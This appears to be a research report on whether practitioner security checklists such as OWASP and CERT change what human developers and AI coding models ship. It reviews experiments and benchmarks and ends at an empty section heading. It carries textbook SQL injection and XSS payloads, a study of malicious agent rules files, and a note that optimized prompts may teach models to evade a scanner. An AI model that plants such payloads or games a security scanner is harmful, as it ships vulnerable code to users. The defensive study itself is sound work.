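# Do practitioner-written safety checklists change what AI agent developers ship?

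## What the checklists are and how they could change software

Security checklists for software developers list risks to avoid, practices to follow or properties to verify, as separate items that someone can mark as done, not done or irrelevant. Working security professionals write most of them and publish them for free, and developers can ignore them. The best known come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Since 2025, security professionals have also published similar guidance for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions through tools with limited human supervision. The agent lists have almost no track record, so most evidence on whether such guidance works has to come from the older lists, which have been around for more than two decades.

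OWASP is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write its guidance. It was founded in 2001 and published its first Developer Guide in 2002 (OWASP, 2023). Its most famous document, the Top 10, followed in 2003. Its output has since grown well beyond what one developer could read. OWASP (2025) counted more than 250 active projects, 62 of them new that year. People who say they "follow OWASP" may therefore mean different things. Four documents account for most of the evidence.

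### A risk list, a practice list, a reviewer's list and a standard

The eighth edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), known as the OWASP Top 10, ranks Broken Access Control first, followed by Security Misconfiguration, Software Supply Chain Failures, Cryptographic Failures, Injection, Insecure Design, Authentication Failures, Software or Data Integrity Failures, Security Logging and Alerting Failures, and Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions. The team selected eight of the risks using test data on more than 2.8 million applications and let practitioners choose the other two in a survey, because reliable tests for a new weakness can take years to develop.

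The ten entries are broad categories that together cover 248 types of weakness from CWE, the public catalogue of such types. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) recounts that the list began as a set of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break a system's security policy) for developers to fix at once, and that its categories have grown broader and less concrete over the years. Developers can't quickly check off a category as broad as "Insecure Design". OWASP describes the Top 10 as primarily an awareness document and rates it the "bare minimum" when used as a coding standard or peer review checklist.

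The Secure Coding Practices guide, whose second version dates from November 2010, is much closer to a checklist in the ordinary sense. OWASP describes it as 17 pages of practices for any programming language that emphasize what to build rather than how attacks work. In *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training*, Šmarjov (2020) counted 202 items in the guide. Of these, 35 concern authentication and passwords, 23 concern access control and only 3 concern output encoding, the main defence against one of the two attacks explained below. OWASP has since archived the project and moved its checklists into the Developer Guide.

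OWASP wrote the *Code Review Guide* for use when a second developer reads a change before it joins the product. Its second edition came out in 2017 with help from a US Department of Homeland Security grant. The checklist is in an appendix, with pass and fail columns. One item reads "Is password stored in an encrypted format?" and several others appear twice, word for word. In *Less is More*, an experiment on code reviewers, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) counted 78 items in the official list. OWASP archived the guide's repository in April 2025 with a third edition unfinished.

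Finally, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) lists requirements that a tester can check against a finished application. Requirement 1.2.5, for instance, begins "Verify that the application protects against OS command injection" and then names acceptable protections. OWASP released version 5.0.0 in May 2025. It has about 350 requirements in 17 categories, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, and sorts them into three levels. Yardeni (2026), a member of the working group, writes in *What's New in ASVS v5* that the group dropped architectural requirements to concentrate on properties of the application itself. The group kept an item only if an application would be specifically less secure without it.

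The CERT rules, coordinated by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, apply a similar idea to individual lines of code in C, C++, Java and other languages. The *SEI CERT C Coding Standard* (2016) credits more than 1,900 contributors and reviewers. Published safety or security recommendations for AI agents, which this report calls agent frameworks, now follow the same model. OWASP already has a top ten of agent risks and a guide to building secure agents.

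### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

Two vulnerabilities turn up again and again in the research. Both arise when a program mistakes data for instructions.

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the text of a query:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '[input]'`

A visitor who types `Ann` gets Ann's record. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the query into this:

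`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

In this attack, called SQL injection, the last condition is true of every row, so the database returns every customer. The standard fix is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command.

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a similar attack on a visitor's browser. In an example from the *Code Review Guide*, a page takes whatever follows `name=` in its address and inserts it unchanged into what it displays. With `name=Ann`, the page shows "Ann". If an attacker sends a victim a link ending in `name=<script>alert(1)</script>` and the victim opens it, the victim's browser runs the script. This script only opens a message box, but a malicious one could act on the site as the victim. The fix is to encode the output so that the browser displays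 the angle brackets as characters instead of treating them as code.

Developers once had to remember to apply these remedies every time. Modern frameworks, the ready-made code most applications are built on, now usually apply them automatically, to the point where NVISO thinks a developer almost has to make an effort to introduce either flaw. A protection that developers get without having to remember it is called a safe default. When SQL injection or XSS becomes rarer, safe defaults are the obvious alternative to checklists as an explanation.

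### From a published list to less harm

OWASP promised that the Secure Coding Practices "will mitigate most common software vulnerabilities". Wichita State University's *OWASP Top Ten Security Risks* repeats a claim that using the Top 10 is perhaps the most effective first step towards a development culture that produces more secure code. These are causal claims, and many conditions must be met for them to come true.

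Someone publishes the guidance, and developers or their managers learn that it exists. A team then adopts it, which here means only that the team says it uses the guidance. Next, the team adheres to it, which means doing what it recommends. That work prevents flaws during development, so fewer vulnerabilities remain in the product people use and attackers do less damage.

This chain can fail at any step. The extra work can stop a team that knows the guidance from adopting it. In an example from the *Code Review Guide*, a company with 5,000 developers adds 15 minutes a week to each developer's work and needs about 30 more full-time developers to keep pace. Later in the chain, a team may follow every rule and still ship an insecure design. The Software Engineering Institute calls conformance with its C rules necessary but not sufficient for secure software.

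No single kind of study covers every step from hearing about a checklist to shipping software. Surveys and interviews can show who has heard of a document and who claims to use it, but not what happened to the code. Experiments start at the middle steps. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave some of their 150 participants a checklist derived from OWASP's and recorded who found two planted vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The participants didn't have to find the checklist themselves or persuade a manager to allow time for it, and no product shipped at the end. Experiments on AI models that write code cover much the same steps, with the guidance in the model's instructions.

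Comparisons between teams relate checklist adoption to vulnerabilities in the deployed product, often without measuring adherence. Source-code studies start later in the chain, at adherence. They count rule violations, usually by static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), and the more ambitious ones also test whether code with more violations has more vulnerabilities. Trends in CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, show only vulnerability totals, which checklists, safe defaults and changes in reporting all affect. Audits of AI agents on the market can establish which protections a product has or its developer claims, but a product may have a protection for reasons unrelated to a checklist. Harm is the hardest link to observe, so most research counts vulnerabilities instead.

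A worked example with invented numbers shows how much a long chain can reduce a checklist's effect. In the example, 1,000 teams would each ship ten vulnerabilities of kinds that a checklist addresses, or 10,000 in all. Every link after publication works 80% of the time.

| Link | Invented share | Vulnerabilities the checklist can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that know the checklist | 80% of all teams | 8,000 |
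| Teams that adopt it | 80% of those | 6,400 |
| Relevant items that adopters carry out | 80% | 5,120 |
| Completed items that keep the flaw out of the code | 80% | 4,096 |
| Prevented flaws that stay out of the deployed product, with no later change bringing them back | 80% | 3,277 |
| Absent vulnerabilities that spare someone harm, because the attacker finds no other way in | 80% | 2,621 |

Although none of the rows looks bad, the teams ship only 33% fewer vulnerabilities of these kinds, and harm falls by 26% if each vulnerability would have done equal damage. With adoption at 30% and everything else unchanged, the reductions are 12% and 10%. If the checklist also addresses only half of the vulnerabilities that matter, the overall reductions are 6% and 5%.

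Researchers studying this imaginary industry could also correctly find a large effect in a laboratory and a small one in the vulnerability statistics. An experimenter who gave developers the list would find 64% fewer flaws in their code, because only two of the links apply (80% of 80%). Someone who compared adopters' products with those of other teams would find 51% fewer vulnerabilities in the adopters' products. An analyst with totals for the whole industry would find the 33% reduction.

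Unlike real teams, the teams in the example all start with the same ten vulnerabilities, which makes comparing teams look more reliable than it is in practice. If careful teams are both more likely to adopt a checklist and more likely to write safe code without one, the adopters will look better even when the checklist does nothing. This confounding is the main reason to be wary of such comparisons.

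### Saying that a team uses a checklist, and using it

The gap between adoption and adherence is easy to overlook because adoption is much easier to measure. Šmarjov studied a technology company with around 300 software engineers that had introduced the 202-item checklist in 2018. The data recorded only whether someone had filled in each project's checklist. Šmarjov took the developers' answers on trust and did not assess how many of the requirements they had met. A team that worked through every item would look the same in the data as a team that ticked every box in ten minutes.

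The documents differ in how far they support claims beyond adoption. The Software Engineering Institute says code conforms to the CERT C rules only if it contains no violations, apart from recognised exceptions that the developers have documented in the source. The OWASP Top 10 does not support a claim like that. OWASP discourages tool vendors from claiming full coverage of the list because no tool can test for some of the risks, so such claims are untrue. A claim to comply with the Top 10 is therefore only a claim to have adopted it, even if the speaker means more.

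Even when a standard is precise and a team is willing, partial adherence can look complete. Yardeni demonstrates this with a small service that checks one-time login codes and should allow five guesses. It admitted 47 out of 50, because the program read the count of failures, compared it with the limit and wrote the new count in separate steps, and other guesses were processed between them. The first repair follows ASVS requirement 15.4.1, on safe access to shared data, and Go's automatic detector for unsafe access then reports nothing. But the steps are still separate, so extra guesses can still get through. Preventing this takes requirement 15.4.2, which makes the check and the update a single indivisible operation. A developer who stopped at the clean report would ship the flaw despite having adopted the standard and followed part of it in good faith.

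### How voluntary is voluntary?

OWASP cannot compel anyone to use its lists, but its readers' customers often can. OWASP suggested the Secure Coding Practices guide as a source of requirements for contracts with outside developers, and it names procurement as one of the purposes of the ASVS. CREST, which accredits security testing companies, runs a programme based on the ASVS. If a supplier's largest customer writes the ASVS into a contract, the supplier has to accept it or lose the contract.

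The industry came to use even the Top 10 as a standard, though its authors resisted this. Andrew van der Stock, a lead author, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he had put a warning at the front of the 2007 edition: "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such." He thought the industry did so anyway because ten items look like a manageable amount of work. OWASP (2017) later called the list "the de facto application security standard".

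How voluntary a checklist is also depends on a person's position in the company. At the firm that Šmarjov studied, management chose to adopt the checklist, then made it one of the checks that every project had to complete before handing its work to a maintenance team, so developers had to fill it in. Such pressure, whether from a manager, a customer or an auditor, affects adoption first, because the person applying it sees the completed form. Whether it also improves adherence depends on whether that person looks at the code.

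## Experiments that gave developers security guidance

Braz and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a security checklist helps code reviewers. They wrote a 160-line Java change that registers users for a web service, and planted two flaws in it. When a database error occurred, the program logged the failed query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function. A hash function turns a password into a string of fixed length, so that a site can check the password without storing it. MD5 is so fast that someone who steals the database can test huge numbers of guesses.

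The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to four groups. The first group simply reviewed the code. The researchers told the second group that they were interested in security problems and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth groups got the same message plus a checklist, and had to mark every item yes, no or irrelevant.

The researchers drew both checklists from OWASP's 78 items. They first cut these to 22, because the literature on checklists recommends a single page, and kept some items that were irrelevant to the change, as would happen in practice. They then cut the list to 7 items, all relevant. This shorter list is close to a best case, since developers don't normally know in advance which items a change will need. Two security engineers who tried the task with the 22-item version found both flaws and confirmed which items pointed to them.

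| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 | Both flaws pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 44 of 82 (54%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 36 of 70 (51%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |

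(The paper's own table has 61% for the 28 of 41 reviewers who found MD5 with the short checklist. The correct figure is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who received the instruction, a short note at the top of the task, were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. Most readers will take this for a ratio of probabilities, but it is a ratio of odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The uninstructed reviewers found a flaw 8 times and missed one 58 times, for odds of 0.14. The three instructed groups together found 127 and missed 107, for odds of 1.19, or 8.6 times as high. The detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, about 4.5 times, which is still a large increase.

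Neither checklist produced a significant gain beyond the instruction. The best guess from these data is that the checklists added little, but the experiment was far too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 143 participants, but they acknowledge that this figure applies only to the comparison with the uninstructed group. Only 117 participants are relevant to the checklist question. By a standard calculation, two groups of 41 have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference only if the checklist raises detection of the MD5 flaw from 61% to about 88%. Detecting a rise to 71%, which would still be worthwhile, would take around 350 people in each group. For the short checklist and the MD5 flaw, the paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than half to about four times the odds of detection with the instruction alone.

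Dropout is another problem. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and the researchers removed 15 more who had made no comments or skipped the whole checklist. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but people may drop out of each group for different reasons. If impatient reviewers quit when they saw a checklist, those who remained would be unusually diligent, and the checklist would seem more effective than it was. The final group sizes show no sign of a large imbalance, and the groups reported similar experience. But the results describe people willing to finish a demanding review for a five-dollar donation to charity. Developers who have a deadline and can skip the checklist may do worse with it than these volunteers did.

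Reviewers who didn't get the instruction often said they had been thinking about something else, and one had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The only one of them to notice the logged password worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about card numbers in logs. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, though ten said they could have found the flaws without it. The checklist helped least when people didn't know that MD5 was weak. Six of them blamed their lack of knowledge, and one had considered MD5 a good choice. If an item is only a question about whether an algorithm is strong, the reader has to know the answer or look it up.

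### Asking for security

Asking developers for security can change the code they write. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students a working day to add registration and login to a social network. They asked half of the students to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Everyone in the second group stored the passwords as plain text, although some understood good security practice. The team then repeated the design with 20 more students. Across the two studies, 12 of the 20 students who were asked for security achieved at least some, while none of the 20 who weren't asked stored passwords securely.

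Half of the students worked with Spring, a framework that includes a ready-made method for storing passwords safely. Developers still have to choose to use it, and no student did so successfully without a request. Among students who received a request and implemented some security, all but one of the Spring users scored six out of seven for the quality of their solution. Scores for those who built the protection themselves ranged from two to six. The request therefore seems to have determined whether students implemented any security, and Spring's built-in method seems to have improved the quality of their solutions.

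Of the 28 students who failed to store passwords securely, 15 said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. To test this claim, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers for a similar job, excluding one who suspected a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers given a security request stored passwords securely, compared with 4 of the 21 without one (odds ratio 6.55, 95% confidence interval 1.44 to 37.04). The low rate among freelancers without a request casts doubt on the students' claim.

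Some of this gap may reflect who took the job. At a fee of 100 euros, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the offer that mentioned security, and 12 of 18 accepted the one that didn't. Developers who felt unsure about security could have turned the first offer down, which would leave a more capable group. The follow-up avoids this problem because it compares the same freelancers' work before and after a request for security. When 18 freelancers submitted insecure work, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely, and 12 then added hashing. The 18 took a median of about three hours over the request, and one asked for another 20 euros.

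The experiment set a low bar for "secure", since any hashing was enough. Five of the 13 successful freelancers in the requested group used MD5 with no salt, the random text that a program should add to each password so that identical passwords produce different hashes. The researchers gave these solutions one point out of seven, and the same weakness was one of the vulnerabilities planted in the code review experiment. Another four freelancers who had received the request used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Developers who are asked for security may try to provide it, but they also need to know that the method they learned years ago no longer works.

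In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (2021), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked freelancers to review insecure password-related code snippets and reminded half of them about security. The reminder significantly increased their attention to security, but almost half of all participants still wanted to release the insecure code. In an experiment summarised in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), several developers missed a common, easily detected vulnerability, and a significant share of them found it once the researchers told them the code contained a vulnerability.

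Asking developers to think before coding, without mentioning security, appears to do less. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues asked 138 developers to write code for storing a password, and had half of them first write a specification of how it should behave. This had only a small positive effect on security. Even an explicit warning may not be enough on harder tasks. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. None produced a fully secure implementation either way. Everyone received the warning, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

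### A code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. The code is much broader than a security checklist but, like one, is meant to influence what developers do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer. In each of 11 short cases, they chose between two actions or said that they were unsure. In one case, the developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Several cases came from dilemmas that programmers had described online.

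One group of 78 people read a short version of the ACM code and could open the full text, while the other group of 90 did not see it. The groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 cases, for students or for professionals. The largest gap among the professionals was in a case about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same action. This gap was not significant after the researchers allowed for the number of tests. They acknowledge that they might have found differences with a larger sample, and they measured only what people said they would do.

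However, McNamara and colleagues' comparison group also received a reminder, like the second group in the code review experiment. The researchers told the group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The experiment therefore tested what the text of a code of ethics adds for people who have just heard that ethics matters to their employer. The result might differ for an employer that had never mentioned ethics.

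Students who mentioned one concrete example did answer differently. Nineteen brought up the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests, and none of them was willing to write test-evading software in a similar case. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing. The study did not control which students knew about the scandal, so those who mentioned it may have differed in other ways. Still, like the bank employee who spotted the logged password, they had a specific failure in mind.

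### Checklists for finding ordinary bugs

Researchers have studied checklists longest in formal code inspection, a structured process from the 1970s in which reviewers prepare separately and then meet to discuss the code. Most of these experiments concern defects in general, and their results are mixed. Braz and colleagues describe an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as those who read the code in their own way. Akinola and Osofisan, who also studied students, found no significant difference in efficiency. Porter and colleagues, as well as Lanubile and Visaggio, found no significant difference in how many defects reviewers noticed in requirements documents.

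Modern code review is lighter. Reviewers usually work through a website at different times and see only the changed lines, so the older results may not apply. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested checklists in this setting and published their design and analysis plan in advance. They analysed 67 developers, each given three changes to review: 29 had no guidance, 23 had a checklist, and 15 had a checklist that the software led them through item by item.

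Most reviewers found few of the defects. The average was 12.5% in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% in the two large ones. In the small change, reviewers found an average of 7% without guidance, 14% with the checklist and 20% with the guided version. The order reversed in one large change, where they found 9% without guidance, 7% with the checklist and 6% with the guided version. In the other, they found 1%, 4% and 2%, respectively.

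Some of these differences were statistically significant. The guided version's advantage on the small change disappeared once the researchers accounted for stress, time spent and hours already worked that day, but the checklist's speed advantage on the hardest change remained. However, the study tested two kinds of guidance on three changes with more than one measure of performance, so we would expect a few significant results by chance. Also, 72% of the participants did not commonly review code. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that they found no strong relationship between guidance and performance, which seems right.

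*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, describes checklists as helpful in complex reviews and possibly harmful in simple ones. The experiment just described supports at most the claim about complex reviews. On the simple change, the checklist group did better than the unguided group, though not significantly.

### The reminder explanation

Braz and colleagues' result could mean that security checklists add nothing. It could also mean that a checklist works mainly by reminding people to think about security, which the instruction had already done for the comparison group. In the first case, introducing a checklist should change nothing at a company whose reviewers have never had a security instruction. In the second, the company should see a large improvement, but it could get most of it from a single-sentence reminder.

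The reminder explanation fits the evidence better. Reviewers with either checklist found 83 of 152 possible flaws, or 55%, compared with 12% for reviewers who received neither a checklist nor instruction. A company that hands out a security checklist is also telling its reviewers to look for security problems, so this comparison is closer to what happens when a team adopts a checklist. The password experiments also support the reminder explanation, because the request contained almost no technical advice but still changed what people wrote. McNamara and colleagues' null result is compatible with this explanation too.

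Braz and colleagues did not include a group of reviewers who received a checklist without a separate instruction, so they could not measure how strong a reminder a checklist is by itself. A checklist given without comment may be a weak reminder, particularly if it comes with four other forms.

The reviewers' own accounts also partly conflict with this explanation. Eight said that the checklist made them go back and recheck the code for the logged password, even though the instruction had already reminded them about security. If those accounts are accurate, the items had some effect beyond the instruction's, and the checklist groups should have found that flaw more often. Yet detection was 46% in all three groups: instruction alone, 22 items and 7 items. These reviewers may have caught the flaw anyway on a second reading, or the items may have helped some people and distracted others, leaving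 the total unchanged.

Both planted flaws were well known and sat in 160 lines of code, which a motivated person could read in full. A checklist's content should matter more when the code is long, when reviewers would not think of the flaw, or when an item supplies a missing fact. For example, "Is the algorithm strong?" will not help a developer who trusts MD5, but "replace MD5 with one of these functions" might. In an experiment by Gorski and colleagues, summarised by Naiakshina and colleagues, a programming library gave developers a warning and advice about insecure code, and 73% of those who received it improved their code. Because the library combined a reminder with a specific answer when the developer needed it, this result also cannot separate the effects of the two. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports about a third fewer security findings when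 AI models that write code received an OWASP-aligned instruction, with the same uncertainty about the cause.

A better test would vary the instruction and the checklist separately, so that one group gets only the checklist. It would need several hundred people in each group and at least one flaw that most participants do not already recognise. No replication of this kind appears to have been published since 2022.

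### From one task to months of work

All these experiments measure the effect of guidance soon after people receive it. Most of the reviews took less than half an hour, the students had a day, and the freelancers took about three days on average. A development team, by contrast, would see the same checklist hundreds of times.

The rate of flaws is also unrealistically high. Every reviewer in Braz and colleagues' experiment had two vulnerabilities to find, whereas most changes in a real project contain none. *SeRe* (2026) cites research in which only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. A reviewer who looks for security problems fifty times and finds none might reasonably stop looking so hard. If a checklist helps mostly by reminding reviewers to look, this is a serious concern, because people get used to reminders.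 But repetition could also turn the reminder into a habit that no longer needs the list, and the experiments give no evidence either way.

Experiments with short tasks can also underestimate a checklist's effect. A team that keeps failing the same item may add an automatic test for it or switch to a library that prevents the flaw. Either step could protect thousands of later changes, including those that nobody reviews carefully, but a single session would not capture this. Short tasks also leave out the work and delays involved in fixing flaws. Nobody in the review experiment had to repair the flaws, persuade a colleague to do so or postpone a release. Naiakshina and colleagues chose a day-long assignment partly so that students would have to choose between security and working features. They warn that very small, focused tasks would not have revealed most of the problems they saw.

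Longer experiments are possible. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* compared several inspection methods over a long period while professional developers built a commercial product. A similar trial could assign some teams a security checklist for a year and count the vulnerabilities later found in their products, but nobody seems to have published one. Šmarjov's company study followed real projects but did not assign the checklist at random.

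*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed and observed 15 professional engineers who used AI coding assistants, and found that their attention to security was shifting from writing code to reviewing it. If that holds more widely, reminding reviewers about security matters more than it did in 2022. The assistant that writes the code can also receive the guidance.

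## Experiments that gave coding models security guidance

AI models now write much of the code in new software, including AI agents. A developer can put a security checklist in a model's instructions so that the model receives it with every task, even when the deadline is tight. One person needs to add the checklist only once, but the model still has to follow it, and the resulting software still has to work.

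Developers can give a model security guidance in several ways. They can put it in the system prompt, which comes before every request, or in a rules file in the project's folder, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of each session. Some teams keep their rules on a server, where the agent can look up those that apply to its task. A model can also use a checklist to review code after writing it. All these methods only add text to the model's input, so the model can still write insecure code. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, note that Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not as enforced configuration.

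### BaxBench and its successors

Many evaluations of AI-written code only count suspicious patterns, so a program can score well without working. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tested whether programs worked and whether they were secure. They asked 11 models to write the server side of 28 small web applications in each of 14 frameworks, for 392 tasks in total. They ran functional tests on each program and then attacked it with exploits written by security experts. A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program may still have untested weaknesses if every exploit fails.

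The best model in 2025 wrote a working program that withstood the exploits in 35% of tasks, and exploits succeeded against about half of all working programs. Those scores are now out of date. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites published BaxBench scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 56% without security guidance and 69% with a list of the weaknesses that the exploits target. Vero and colleagues call that list unrealistic, because a developer would have to foresee every weakness. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and stronger models have followed. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) automatically writes functional tests and exploits, which should make it easier to extend such benchmarks as models improve.

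Farinha tested more realistic guidance. An automatic selector, which had no information about the exploits, read each task and returned requirements from a security manual. In two runs, Opus 4.7 worked as an agent in Claude Code, and in a third, Opus 4.5 answered a single request. The table shows how many programs, out of 28, passed the functional tests and how many of those also withstood the exploits.

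| Model and framework | No security text | Requirements from the manual | List of the tested weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 agent, FastAPI | 23 work, 16 also secure | 18 work, 15 also secure | 22 work, 20 also secure |
| Opus 4.7 agent, Flask | 24 work, 18 also secure | 19 work, 16 also secure | 18 work, 15 also secure |
| Opus 4.5, FastAPI | 26 work, 17 also secure | 21 work, 18 also secure | 27 work, 23 also secure |

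Across the three runs, 22 of the 73 working programs were vulnerable without security text, compared with 9 of 58 with the manual's requirements. But fewer programs worked with the requirements, so the number that were both working and secure hardly changed (51 without them, 49 with them). Farinha, who wrote the manual, generated only one program per task in each condition, so small differences are weak evidence of an effect. When Santos de Moura and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task, with and without a malicious rules file, about one pair in seven differed in security, and the differences favoured each condition equally often.

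Some of the measured loss of function comes from how the tests were written. In the Opus 4.5 run, six programs written with the security requirements failed, although their counterparts written without security text had passed. Four of the six were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". Another rejected logins because the request contained an extra field. Most customers would accept the password rule, but the login change could lock out every user of an existing app that sends the extra field. The other two programs had ordinary bugs, such as a validator that rejected every valid expression.

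The same requirements had a larger effect on DualGauge, a benchmark of short programming tasks. With Opus 4.7, the share of 59 Python programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%, while the share that passed every functional test fell from 42% to 34%. The number of programs that passed both sets of tests increased from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A language model graded the results, and it gave security passes to two programs that had not run.

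Guidance may do less for changes to existing software. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 186 open-source feature requests that human programmers had originally implemented with vulnerable code. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of them and secure code for 11.8%, and hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. The model is from May 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The difficulty may last longer, because a model building a new application can choose safe settings from the start, while existing software already has its settings.

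### What specific rules add to a reminder

Farinha's experiment had no group that received only a general reminder. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) included such a condition in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, which tested six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model received 142 tasks from the CyberNative collection in each of three programming languages. The models worked first without security text, then with a general request for secure code, and then with descriptions of likely weaknesses and their remedies. Another model, given only the task, had chosen those weaknesses from the CWE catalogue.

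The researchers also tested open models on CWEval, a set of 119 tasks with functional and security tests. They counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed. The table includes the two open models from 2026.

| Test | No security text | General reminder | Specific weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberNative, six commercial models: safe code | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
| CWEval, Qwen3.6-27B: working code | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.6% |
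| CWEval, Qwen3.6-27B: working and secure | 71.4% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| CWEval, Gemma 4 31B: working code | 89.9% | 90.8% | 86.6% |
| CWEval, Gemma 4 31B: working and secure | 60.5% | 79.0% | 82.4% |

The 21.8% figure makes current models look worse than they are in ordinary work. Some CyberNative tasks explicitly ask for something unsafe, such as copying a long string into a space too small for it, and a model given no security text tends to comply. CyberNative also has no functional tests. A small model that the researchers trained for the purpose judged whether the code was safe.

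On CyberNative, the reminder accounted for 62.5 of the 73.6 percentage points gained. Guidance on specific weaknesses then eliminated about 70% of the remaining unsafe programs and helped every model in every language. It helped much less on CWEval. Compared with the reminder, it increased the number of tasks with a working and secure solution by two for Qwen and four for Gemma, but reduced the number with any working solution by two for Qwen and five for Gemma. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a consensus that guidance on specific weaknesses consistently beats general instructions. The CWEval results support a small advantage in security, with some loss of function.

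The advantage depends on choosing the right weaknesses. On four older open models, code was safe 33.9% of the time with the reminder, 44.2% with a list of random weaknesses and 91.2% with a list of relevant ones. The random list probably works as a longer reminder. This fits research cited in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), in which adding rules helped but the benefit was not closely related to their content. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, though, most of the gain came from relevance, and relevant risks are easier to identify when each benchmark task is built around one.

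The timing of the guidance also seems to matter. When the open models drafted code and then looked for weaknesses and repaired them, their code was safe in 54.9% of cases. A review step can still catch problems, but in this experiment it helped much less than naming the relevant weaknesses before the model started.

Naming a well-known checklist in a prompt does not supply its contents. Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, asked two older models for secure code, with and without mentioning OWASP, CERT and MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue. Scanners flagged 72.6% of GPT-4o's files with the names and 72.5% without them, compared with 76.3% when the prompt did not ask for security. The scanners may have missed some improvement. The tasks also came from CyberNative, and Xu and colleagues found that CodeQL, one of the two scanners, classified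 code from that collection correctly only half the time.

Examples of a model's own mistakes may help it more than a list of general risks. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched for harmless requests that led models to write vulnerable code. On 250 such requests, leading models still produced a detectable vulnerability 23% of the time when the prompt asked for secure code and named the relevant weaknesses. The rate for ordinary requests should be lower. A program then repeatedly rewrote the system prompt in response to the failures. The final prompts reduced vulnerable code by up to 48%, and the code passed about as many functional tests as before. However, the same scanner guided the rewriting and measured the result, so the prompts may partly have taught the models to avoid triggering that scanner's rules.

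Checklists did not measurably improve the performance of Braz and colleagues' human reviewers beyond the effect of the reminder. Most of the models' improvement also came from the reminder, but specific guidance clearly improved their results further. Sample size may explain part of the difference, because Xu and colleagues had 2,556 programs in each condition, while the groups of reviewers were small. The tasks also differed, since the reviewers looked for flaws in someone else's code and the models wrote their own.

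### Rule sets that companies and foundations promote

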